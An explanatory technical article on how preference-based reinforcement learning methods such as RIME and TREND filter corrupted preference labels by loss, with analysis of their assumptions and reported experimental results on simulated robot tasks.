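# Small-loss selection for filtering corrupted preferences in preference-based reinforcement learning

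## Why would a high loss reveal a wrong preference label?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Someone has to program that reward, which is hard for a goal like "walk naturally". Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the reward from comparisons. A teacher, usually a person, watches two short segments of the agent's behaviour and labels one as better. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour from many of these labelled pairs, and the agent trains on the scores.

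Teachers sometimes mark the wrong segment as better, by accident or by design. These labels are called corrupted, and the error rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Small-loss selection tries to limit the damage by training the reward model only on the labels it currently fits well. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, and *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which three reward models select labels for one another. It isn't obvious that this should work, because a label the model fits badly might be wrong, or it might be the one the model could learn the most from.

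### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that preference-based reinforcement learning works with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. RIME and TREND both extend *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later algorithm designed to need fewer comparisons. PEBBLE does not filter noisy labels, so it serves as the baseline for methods that do.

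PEBBLE starts without a teacher. For the first 10,000 steps the agent earns an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, because a randomly twitching robot gives a teacher little to judge. Then a cycle begins:

1. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience and asks the teacher which is better.
2. It fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
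3. It rescores the whole store of past experience with the updated reward model.
4. The agent trains on those scores and keeps acting, which adds new behaviour to the store. After a fixed number of steps the cycle returns to the first stage.

By default, PEBBLE draws a large batch of candidate pairs and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50, because labels for those pairs should be the most informative. When humans labelled the pairs, each segment was a one-second video clip, and 50 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. On three standard locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 400 and 1,400 labels. With 1,400, it matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

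### From scores to a loss

Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's scores over every step of segment A. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such sums into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the sums counts. Equal sums give 0.5, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which compares this prediction with the teacher's label:

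loss = −[ y(A) ln P(A is better) + y(B) ln P(B is better) ]

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the teacher chose A, the reverse if the teacher chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. For any label that names a winner, the formula shrinks to −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. Three pairs show how it behaves:

| Pair | Probability given to the labelled winner | Loss | Loss if the label were reversed |
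|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 |

A filter drops the third pair whether it discards the third of the labels with the highest losses or every label with a loss above, say, 2. The second pair's loss would be the same whichever segment the teacher had chosen, so it carries no information about that label.

The third pair would also change the reward model most. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in summed scores has size 1 − p, which is 0.98 for the third pair and 0.1 for the first, so a label the model confidently contradicts has almost ten times the effect of one it fits well. Dropping the third pair therefore removes the most harmful item in the set if its label is wrong, but the strongest correction if its label is right.

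### Why errors tend to fit late

A high loss means that the model and the label disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The argument for blaming the label depends on the order in which neural networks learn. Networks can memorise even completely random labels if they train for long enough. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on two image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photographs, after randomising between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise.

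The usual explanation is that correct labels reinforce one another. Thousands of correctly labelled images of the digit 3 all train a network towards the same rule, while a 3 labelled "8" is an exception that the network has to learn separately. Early in training, correct labels therefore mostly have low losses and wrong ones mostly have high losses. Later the network memorises the exceptions too, and the difference in loss disappears.

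*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned that period into a training rule. Two networks look at each batch of examples, and each passes its lowest-loss examples to the other to train on. The share they discard starts at zero and rises over the first ten passes through the data to match the label error rate. On this account, two networks are safer than one because a network that picks its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes, while a second network with a different starting point makes somewhat different ones.

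In one of the Co-teaching paper's tests, on handwritten digits, 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one particular other digit. An ordinary network reached 57% accuracy. MentorNet, which also selects by small loss but has no exchange between peer networks, reached 81%, and Co-teaching reached 88%. In that test at least, most of the gain over the ordinary network came without the exchange.

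The simplest form of the rule needs only one model. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) proposed adaptive denoising training (ADT) for recommender systems, where a click or a purchase often does not mean that the customer liked the item. At training iteration T, ADT discards the share min(αT, ε) of examples with the highest losses, where α sets how fast the share grows and ε is its maximum. The share starts at zero because an untrained model's losses don't help identify wrong labels.

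Cheng and colleagues later adapted ADT to preferences as a comparison for RIME. On locomotion tasks, their version discards no pairs at the start, 15% at iteration 50, and 30% from iteration 100 onwards. That 30% maximum equalled the true error rate in their test. Han and colleagues also assumed a known error rate, though they suggest estimating it from a validation set when it is unknown. With real teachers, someone has to estimate the error rate, and a bad estimate means either keeping errors or discarding good labels.

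ADT detects errors imprecisely. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases, it discarded nearly half of the purchases that customers later rated badly, and its precision was about twice that of discarding at random. But only about 7% of the purchases were bad, so most of what it discarded was good data. Recommendations still improved, and one standard measure of recall rose by about 16% for the model in question. Wang and colleagues had 2.7 million purchases, so they could lose that good data and still have enough to train on.

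### What the rule takes for granted

Small-loss selection requires most preference labels to be correct. Otherwise the model first learns the wrong shared pattern, and the correct labels get the high losses. Preference labels tolerate less random error than image labels with several classes. With five image classes and half of the labels randomly wrong, the right class still appears 50% of the time and each wrong class only 12.5%. A preference label that names a winner has only two possible values, so at a 45% error rate the right answer leads by just 55% to 45%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

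The errors must also have no pattern that the model could learn. Uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped, meets this condition. But if a teacher always prefers the faster-looking gait, even when the robot is about to fall, the reward model can learn that habit as easily as it learns the task, and the wrong labels then have low losses. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) call errors feature-dependent noise when their likelihood depends on what the two segments look like.

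The most intuitive example is a teacher who errs more often when two segments are nearly alike. These errors defeat the filter for a different reason, which is that correct and wrong labels have similar losses. If the reward model gives the truly better segment a probability of 0.55, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80, and ordinary variation between pairs can easily hide that gap. At a probability of 0.98, the two losses would be 0.02 and 3.91.

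Finally, the model must already be partly right. Han and colleagues state that small losses indicate clean labels only if the classifier is reliable enough. Even then, a high loss can mean that an example is hard, not mislabeled. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts for a single pass through real, unaltered data, and found many examples so hard that the networks consistently misclassified them. A filter that uses only losses therefore can't distinguish a correct label on a hard or unfamiliar pair from a wrong label.

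### Why reinforcement learning is a difficult setting

Preference datasets are much smaller than the image datasets behind the memorisation argument. Those hold 50,000 or more training examples, while PEBBLE uses 400 to 1,400 labels for a locomotion task. Arpit and colleagues found that networks take longer to memorise larger datasets, which suggests that a reward model with a few hundred labels will start memorising sooner and leave less time for filtering. A filter that drops 30% of 1,400 labels also discards 420 human judgments, and losing any correct ones among them matters more when labels are scarce.

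The data also change as the agent learns. Early labels might compare different ways of falling over. Once the agent has learned to stand, the reward model might receive its first comparisons between two ways of walking. It has no good basis for scoring these, so some correct labels will have high losses because the behaviour is new. Cheng and colleagues identify this shift as a central obstacle to borrowing methods from image classification, which assume that all examples come from one fixed distribution.

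PEBBLE also makes filtering harder because it selects pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference probability is near 0.5, where a new label has a loss of about 0.69 whether it is right or wrong. The filter can distinguish right from wrong labels on these pairs only after the model has learned more from other pairs. Selecting easier pairs would make wrong labels easier to detect but would reduce performance on harder tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random on a four-legged walking task.

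Filtering errors can feed back into later training. If the filter drops good labels, the reward model gets worse. PEBBLE then rescores all past experience with that model, the agent drifts towards whatever now scores well, and the next pairs come from that behaviour. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on one part of this chain. If the reward model is off by δ on average, the agent's estimate of its long-run reward can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. At the usual value of 0.99, that is 100 times δ. Typical errors should be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound helps explain why a modest number of bad labels can do so much harm.

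### How much harm wrong labels do without a filter

Measuring the harm requires knowing which labels are wrong, and nobody knows this when the teachers are human. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead used scripted teachers, short programs with access to the task's true reward. The basic teacher always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. The "mistake" teacher does the same but reverses its answer with a probability of 10%, so its errors are uniform noise. Other versions skip pairs in which neither segment is good, declare ties when the totals are close, give more weight to the end of each segment, or choose at random with odds that favour the better segment.

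B-Pref tested PEBBLE and an updated form of the Christiano method on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with teachers that gave wrong ones. B-Pref also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05 so that no single answer counts as certain, but the gains were marginal. Smoothing softens every label equally, whether correct or wrong, which may be why later work turned to selecting individual labels.

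Later papers often cite B-Pref for the claim that a 10% label error rate can badly damage performance. When Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE, this happened on one task but not another. On the four-legged walking task, its average return was 620 with an error-free teacher and 292 at a 10% error rate, with wide variation between runs. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, PEBBLE still succeeded 93% of the time at a 10% error rate, but only 22% of the time at a 20% error rate.

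Scripted teachers have a weakness, because people do not make mistakes at random. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced a transformer-based reward model, compared scripted labels with human ones and found that they disagreed often enough to make scripted tests misleading. On some easy tasks, the older methods did better with scripted teachers than with people. The "mistake" teacher also produces random errors, which are the kind that small-loss selection is best at catching.

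## How do RIME and TREND choose which labels to trust?

A loss-based filter needs a cutoff between the labels it keeps and the labels it leaves out. ADT discards a preset share of labels, which the user has to match to the error rate. RIME calculates its cutoff from the reward model's own fit, so the user doesn't have to supply an error rate. TREND also uses a preset share, but each of its reward models selects labels for another model instead of for itself.

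### The theorem behind RIME's cutoff

RIME measures the disagreement between a label and the reward model's prediction with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When a label marks one option as the winner, it has no uncertainty of its own, so the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model assigns to that option winning.

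Theorem 4.1 in the RIME paper gives the lowest loss that a corrupted label can have if the reward model fits the correct answers well. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. Then:

1. Let q be the probability that the reward model gives to the truly better segment of a pair. A correct label has a loss of −ln q. Since this is at most ρ, q is at least exp(−ρ).
2. A corrupted label names the other segment, whose probability is 1 − q. That is at most 1 − exp(−ρ).
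3. The corrupted label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)).

When ρ is small, this bound is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2, which is the form that RIME uses. A few values show what the bound is worth:

| Highest loss of a correct label (ρ) | Lowest probability for the truly better segment | Lowest possible loss of a corrupted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
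| 0.69 (ln 2) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

At ρ = 0.3, correct labels have losses of at most 0.3 and corrupted ones have losses of at least 1.35, so any cutoff between those values separates them. The gap closes at ρ = ln 2. Above that, a corrupted label can have a lower loss than a correct one.

The theorem therefore guarantees a clean separation only if the reward model already gives the truly better segment more than half the probability on every pair. This condition follows from the formula but isn't stated in the theorem. It is demanding, because a model that met it would already rank every pair correctly, and any label that contradicted the model would be an error. A low average loss isn't enough, because the proof applies the bound to each pair separately, including pairs with a corrupted label, where the model must already fit the correct label instead. The theorem explains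 why a loss cutoff works well late in successful training, but it doesn't guarantee that a cutoff will work with a half-trained model.

### From the theorem to a working threshold

Nobody can measure ρ directly, because that would require knowing which labels are correct. RIME substitutes the highest divergence among the labels it trained on in the previous round, and keeps every label whose divergence is below

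threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + β·s

The first two terms are the theorem's approximation, with α set to its theoretical value of 0.5. The last term, in which s is the standard deviation of the divergences, adds tolerance. Cheng and colleagues expect losses to fluctuate more when the agent starts behaving in new ways, which raises s and makes correct labels on unfamiliar pairs more likely to pass the filter. They also tried measuring unfamiliarity by the disagreement among the reward model's three networks, but that measure jumped with every new set of labels and made the filter too loose on new data.

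The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. It reaches 1 after 60 epochs of reward-model training on locomotion tasks and after 600 on robot-arm tasks. For example, if ρ were 0.3 and s were 0.4, the threshold would fall from about 2.55 to about 1.75. The filter would at first accept any label whose winner has a predicted probability above 8%, and later only those above 17%.

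The extra tolerance moves the threshold above the theorem's bound, so some corrupted labels can pass even when the theorem's condition holds. The substitute for ρ is also circular, because it depends on the losses of the labels the filter accepted last time, which include any corrupted labels it wrongly accepted and exclude any correct ones it wrongly dropped.

RIME starts the calculation with ρ set to infinity. In the limit, this makes the first threshold infinite too, so the first round of filtering excludes no labels. That is sensible when the reward model has not yet been trained on any preference labels. This result depends on the approximation, because the exact bound falls to zero as ρ grows and would probably reject most of the labels with the same starting value.

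From then on the rule partly corrects itself. When the accepted labels fit well, ρ is small and the threshold rises. Accepting a badly fitting label raises ρ and usually lowers the threshold. If we ignore the tolerance term and set the highest accepted divergence equal to the threshold, the rule settles at a divergence of about 0.70, which means the reward model gives the label a probability just under 50%. Without the tolerance term, the rule therefore tends to keep labels that match the reward model's own ranking and drop the rest.

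### Keep, drop or flip

The thresholds that Cheng and colleagues report are consistent with this. At the end of training, the threshold was 0.711 on Button Press, a robot-arm task, and 0.972 on Walker, a two-legged locomotion task. The filter therefore kept labels whose winner had a predicted probability of at least about 49% on Button Press and about 38% on Walker.

RIME also has a fixed upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, on a label's loss. Above this threshold, the reward model assigns less than a 0.1% probability to the labeled preference. RIME reverses these labels before training on them. It leaves out labels whose losses fall between the two thresholds.

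| Probability given to the labelled winner | Divergence | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | keep | keep |
| 45% | 0.80 | keep | drop |
| 30% | 1.20 | drop | drop |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | flip | flip |

The second row matters most for pairs the reward model rates as nearly equal. If the model gives the truly better segment a 55% chance of being preferred, the final Walker threshold accepts either label, including the wrong one. The Button Press threshold accepts only the label that matches the model, so the teacher's label can't correct the model when the model is wrong about a close pair.

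At first, flipping a label barely changes the reward model, because the flipped label has a loss of at most 0.001 and the slope of the loss is equally small. Its main effect is to reinforce the model's current prediction. Cheng and colleagues describe the benefits as better use of the data and more confident predictions. But confidence is only useful when the model is right, and if the original label was correct, RIME has introduced an error. The 0.1% limit isn't hard to reach. Segments last 50 steps and the score for each step lies between −1 and 1, so an average difference of 0.14 per step is enough.

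RIME stores every label the teacher has given and applies the current threshold to all of them each time it updates the reward model. It can therefore drop a correct label on an unfamiliar pair at first and use it later, once the model has learned more from other pairs.

### Giving the reward model a head start

The filter is least reliable at the beginning of training, when the reward model has learned almost nothing. RIME addresses this with a warm start.

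PEBBLE does not train its reward model during the initial exploration stage, so the model still has random weights when the first preference labels arrive. RIME trains the model during this stage to predict the agent's intrinsic reward, which is the logarithm of the distance between a state and one of its nearest neighbours among the states visited so far. RIME first rescales these rewards to lie between −1 and 1, the range of the model's output.

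Warm-starting the reward model also makes the transition to preference learning smoother. PEBBLE keeps the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) after exploration but resets the Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The new Q-network then learns from a reward model trained on noisy labels, and its poor estimates can make the agent lose what it learned while exploring. With a warm start, the policy, Q-network and reward model all carry over, and they fit the same exploration reward.

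Rare states aren't always good ones, so a reward model that scores them highly might rank an unusual fall above a steady step. A correct label on that pair would then start with a high loss. The unfiltered first round should reduce this problem, because the first labels can correct the model before the threshold excludes any of them.

### How selection errors build up

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a good new gait a 30% chance of beating a bad one. A correct label in favour of the good gait has a loss of 1.20, which is above both final thresholds, so RIME drops it. If a teacher has mislabelled some similar pairs, those labels match the model's prediction, so RIME keeps them. The next update makes the model more confident in its mistake and raises the loss of the correct label further. If that loss passes 6.9, RIME flips the correct label and trains on the flipped label, which is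 wrong.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern confirmation bias. The paper studies reward models for language models, but the circularity is the same: finding the bad labels requires a good reward model, which in turn can't be trained without finding them. In reinforcement learning, the loop also includes the agent's behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold makes the problem worse. A strict threshold drops too many correct labels early in training, when even correct labels have high losses, and a loose one lets in too many wrong labels later. Their moving threshold addresses the timing but not the circularity, because RIME averages its three networks' predictions and uses the average to choose the training data for all three.

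### Three reward models in a ring

TREND tries to break the circle by separating the model that chooses a label from the model that learns from it. It trains three reward models at once, and for each batch of preference pairs:

1. Each model calculates its loss on every label in the batch.
2. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest losses.
3. Model 1 hands its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each model trains only on the labels it receives.

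As in Co-teaching, the exchange helps only if the models make different mistakes, so they start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Huang and colleagues chose three models because earlier methods used three and because an odd number avoids ties. The second reason doesn't obviously apply to the selection, since the models in the ring never vote.

The ring protects only against mistakes that the models don't share. All three learn from the same teacher, so an error with a learnable pattern will have a similarly low loss in each. A mistake can also pass around the ring and return to the model that made it. Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in their two-model system, where exchanging selections can spread errors if noisy labels have already shaped both models' early predictions. To reduce this, they sort the training pairs from easy to hard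 before each pass through the data, so that both models are reasonably accurate by the time they reach the difficult pairs.

TREND has no counterpart to ρ and never flips a label. It always keeps 60% of the labels, whatever their losses. If 40 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong, a perfect selection would keep exactly the 60 correct ones. If 20 are wrong, TREND discards at least 20 correct labels, and if 50 are wrong, it keeps at least 10 wrong ones. Huang and colleagues recommend matching the share kept to the estimated proportion of correct labels, which requires a guess about the error rate that RIME avoids.

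TREND also appears to keep a constant 60% of the labels, whereas Co-teaching starts by keeping them all. If TREND's reward models start out untrained, their first selections will be close to random, so TREND will discard 40% of the labels without lowering the error rate. Details like this are hard to check because, according to Li and colleagues, TREND has no open-source code.

### What the demonstrations add

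Separately from its loss-based label selection, TREND gives the agent one to three recordings of an expert doing the task (one for Button Press, two for opening a drawer and three for hammering). Before any preference learning, the agent learns to copy the expert's actions, a technique called behaviour cloning, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration stage.

The agent continues to copy the expert afterwards. Demonstrations make up half of each training batch at first, and their share falls to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. On this data, the agent minimises the squared difference between its action and the expert's, with a weight of 4 relative to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

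The demonstrations train the agent's policy, not the reward model. They help distinguish correct labels from corrupted ones only indirectly, because a more capable agent produces more informative pairs. They also make a bad reward model less likely to cause bad behaviour, because part of the training pulls the agent towards what the expert did even if the scores are wrong. This helps when many labels are wrong, but it requires an expert who can perform the task. Preferences are attractive partly because they avoid this requirement, since people can recognise a good backflip without being able to make a robot do one.

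### What someone still has to guess

RIME does not need the error rate as an input, but its two thresholds have five settings. Cheng and colleagues kept four of them the same in all their main experiments and changed only the speed at which β falls. They advise having β reach its minimum between a third and a half of the way through training, so the user has to know roughly how long training will last. They also found RIME sensitive to the weight of the tolerance term on Walker, where it had only 1,000 labels, and they list the extra tuning among its limitations. TREND's users mainly have to guess the share of labels to keep and the weight on the demonstrations.

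To estimate the share of wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data and counting the disagreements. This works for large text datasets, but 5% of 1,000 preference labels is only 50. If the true error rate is 40%, an estimate from 50 labels will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues discarded only 30% of labels when 40% had been flipped, and 20% even when they had added no errors.

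### Later uses of the same filter

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-and-text model for most of the labelling. The model scores how well each frame of a segment matches a description such as "open the door", and the segment with the higher total is labelled as preferred. The method then applies RIME's two thresholds to these labels, keeping those with low divergence and flipping those with very high divergence. RIME drops the labels in between, but *Preference VLM* sends a random sample of them to a human.

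A later version of the system, ROVED, keeps RIME's settings for robot-arm tasks. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) begin with 250 labels from a reliable source, either a person or a large vision-language model, so the filter never has to start from less reliable labels alone. The system then draws 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends up to 32 uncertain ones to the reliable source.

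If someone is available to give a second opinion, asking for one is a better way to handle hard but correct labels than discarding them. Ghosh and colleagues call the middle group "uncertain", which is slightly misleading because the group consists largely of labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions, sometimes very confident ones. A pair that the reward model scores at 50/50 has a divergence of 0.69, which would fall just below RIME's final Button Press threshold, so the filter would accept the label unchecked.

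Both RIME and ROVED collect labels while the agent is training. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) work with a fixed set of preferences, and they consider RIME's filter difficult to adapt to that setting. Their method uses every label without trying to identify the corrupted ones. It puts all the preferred segments in one group and all the rejected segments in another, and trains a network to summarise what distinguishes the groups. The agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour and the summary of the preferred group. A corrupted label puts two segments in the wrong groups, but each summary draws on every segment in its group, so a few misplaced ones should have little influence.

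## How many mistaken labels can the filter withstand, and of what kind?

RIME usually works when up to about 30% of labels are wrong at random, provided the teacher supplies more labels as the error rate rises. Cheng and colleagues tested it on three simulated locomotion tasks and three simulated robot-arm tasks, using a scripted teacher and flipping some of its answers at random. They ran every method ten times at each of five error rates up to 30%. The table gives the average over all five rates, with standard deviations. Locomotion scores are returns out of a possible 1,000, and robot-arm scores are success rates.

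| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged walking) | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah (two-legged running) | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped (four-legged walking) | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | 50% ± 30 | 86% ± 23 |
| Sweep Into | 19% ± 30 | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammer | 26% ± 32 | 42% ± 42 |

RIME did little better than PEBBLE on Cheetah, even though random errors do cause harm there. When Li and colleagues ran PEBBLE on this task, its return fell from 635 at a 10% error rate to 466 at 30%. RIME's return fell from 652 to 473.

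### What the filter itself contributes

ADT, the simpler rule that drops a preset share of high-loss labels, provides a useful comparison. These are the results at a 30% error rate:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

ADT achieved nearly all of RIME's gain on Quadruped, 90% of it on Button Press and about half on the other two tasks. ADT had an advantage because the preset share of labels it discards matched the true error rate, but RIME also had one because ADT ran on plain PEBBLE, without a warm start for the reward model.

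When Cheng and colleagues removed the warm start from RIME, its return on Walker fell to 457 and its success rate on Button Press fell to 65%, both below ADT's results. The results vary too much between runs to show that ADT selects labels better, but they give no sign that RIME's calculated threshold beats a preset share when the user knows the error rate.

On Walker, neither half of RIME helped much alone. The warm start by itself scored 483 and the two thresholds by themselves 457, against 741 for the full method. With only 1,000 labels, the filter seems to need a reward model that is already somewhat informative. On Button Press, which had 20,000 labels, the thresholds accounted for most of the improvement. Flipping the labels with the highest losses raised success from 51% to 80%. That gain is larger than one would expect, since the labels have almost no loss after the flip, but the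 standard deviations were about 30 percentage points.

A badly chosen threshold can be worse than none. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, which accepts a label only if the predicted probability of the labeled winner is above 61%, the return on Walker was 98. The best of the five fixed thresholds gave a return of 468, still far below the return with RIME's moving threshold.

### More errors require more labels

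The averages in the first table don't show that the number of labels changed with the error rate. Cheng and colleagues gave every method 500 labels on Walker at error rates below 20% and 1,000 above that. On Hammer, they increased the number from 20,000 to 80,000 at a 30% error rate.

With the smaller number of labels, RIME deteriorated quickly as the error rate rose. Its return on Walker was 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. At 30%, the filter no longer helped on Quadruped or Hammer. RIME scored 117 on Quadruped and 2% on Hammer, while PEBBLE scored 125 and 16%.

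Doubling the labels at that error rate raised RIME's return on Quadruped from 117 to 301 and its success on Button Press from 39% to 80%. PEBBLE gained much less, rising from 125 to 165 on Quadruped and from 18% to 22% on Button Press. So at high error rates, much of the filter's benefit comes from making extra noisy labels useful.

The filter stops working when somewhere between 40% and 45% of the labels are wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME failed at 40% on Cheetah and at 45% on Walker, and that ten times as many labels did not change the outcome. On Walker at 45%, the return rose from 164 with 1,000 labels to 313 with 10,000, while 10,000 labels with a 50% error rate, which carry no information, gave 217. Cheetah's failure is less clear-cut because the extra labels raised its return from 247 to 393.

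### Forty percent wrong, and still a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students from unrelated subjects, with no knowledge of robotics, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They told the students only the goal. Each student labelled clips for a RIME agent and a PEBBLE agent, shuffled together so that the students couldn't tell which agent they were labelling for. Each agent received 100 labels.

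Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. However, RIME had failed on Cheetah when labels were flipped at random at the same rate, even with 10,000 labels.

One plausible explanation is that people make most of their mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal. Learning the wrong order for two similar jumps does little harm to a reward model, whereas randomly reversing labels is just as likely to rank a fall above a clean landing as to swap two similar jumps. Some of the disagreements may also not be mistakes, since a student can reasonably disagree with the experts' formula about which of two half-finished flips is better.

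The task matters too, because a backflip seems to need few labels. An agent trained with PEBBLE had learned one from 50. Running the same task with 40% random flips would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the test is encouraging evidence about human labelers, but it doesn't show that RIME tolerates a 40% error rate in general.

### TREND with and without a demonstration

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs each. Even at 40%, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three. They gave PEBBLE and RIME the same expert demonstrations, and TREND still did better than both at every error rate.

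A separate test on Button Press, with 40% of the labels wrong, shows how much the demonstration contributes. PEBBLE failed completely. Tri-teaching, in which three reward models exchange labels, succeeded about 40% of the time without a demonstration and about 90% with one. A demonstration without tri-teaching prevented total failure but did not produce good performance.

On Hammer, Huang and colleagues measured the quality of the selected labels directly. With 40% of the original labels wrong, about 80% of those that passed the selection were correct. Since TREND keeps 60% of labels, 100 pairs would divide roughly like this:

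| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong labels | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The selection halves the error rate but discards a fifth of the correct labels. Keeping 60 labels at random would have left 24 wrong ones instead of 12. The remaining 12 are also likely to be the hardest to remove, because the reward models give them a fairly high probability. A 20% error rate is still high, since random errors at that rate were enough to ruin PEBBLE's performance on Button Press. The remaining errors may be why the demonstration makes such a difference.

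Exchanging low-loss labels between models helped on Hammer. Success was lower when each model trained on its own low-loss labels, but still higher than PEBBLE's.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 model that can interpret images. On a task in which the robot opens a drawer, 36.4% of Gemini's labels were wrong. An existing method that trains on such labels without filtering them succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On Button Press and Hammer, where up to half of the labels were wrong, TREND struggled too. Gemini-1.5-Flash is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

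### When errors follow a pattern

All the scripted tests so far used uniform noise. Li and colleagues kept RIME's experimental design and changed which labels were wrong, at error rates from 10% to 40%. They tried several forms of feature-dependent noise:

- Similarity noise affects pairs whose segments are close together. The distance comes either from the raw states and actions or from a neural network's compressed summary of them.
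- Magnitude noise depends on how much the segments differ in a physical quantity, such as the torque on the joints. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and confuse the teacher.
- Margin-dependent noise affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores, so the affected pairs change as the model learns.
- Hybrid noise combines margin-dependent noise with one of the other two.

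Margin-dependent noise was often the most damaging of the unmixed noise types. At a 30% error rate on Cheetah, RIME scored 473 under uniform noise and 182 under margin-dependent noise. At 40%, the scores were 309 and 2. On the three robot-arm tasks, margin-dependent noise gave a lower return than uniform noise at every error rate.

This is expected from the loss formula, since right and wrong labels have almost the same loss on these pairs. The two behaviours in a pair may still differ in true quality. Many of the pairs will contain new behaviour that the model hasn't learned to score yet, and the noise then corrupts the labels that would improve the model most. But real teachers can't see the reward model's scores, so they would produce this exact pattern of errors only if the pairs they found difficult were the same ones the model scores almost equally.

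Excluding an adversarial variant, structured noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 26 of 28 comparisons on Cheetah and 21 of 28 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 28 on Walker. Magnitude noise was often easier to handle than uniform noise. At a 40% error rate on Button Press, RIME's return was 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect the pattern in these errors. A simpler possibility is that segments with very different torques also tend to differ in quality, so the reward model becomes confident about them and a wrong label has a high loss.

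The evidence is mixed on whether similarity noise, meaning wrong labels on look-alike pairs, does little damage. On Walker at a 40% error rate, RIME scored 360 with similarity noise and 120 with random errors. But on Hammer, 10% similarity noise cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378, perhaps because two hammering motions can look almost the same even when only one hits its target.

### Do unfiltered methods really win?

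Li and colleagues write that methods without a filter can outperform RIME "in the majority of settings". They base this on a comparison of RIME with three unfiltered methods, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME did worse than this baseline on Cheetah and better on Walker and Quadruped.

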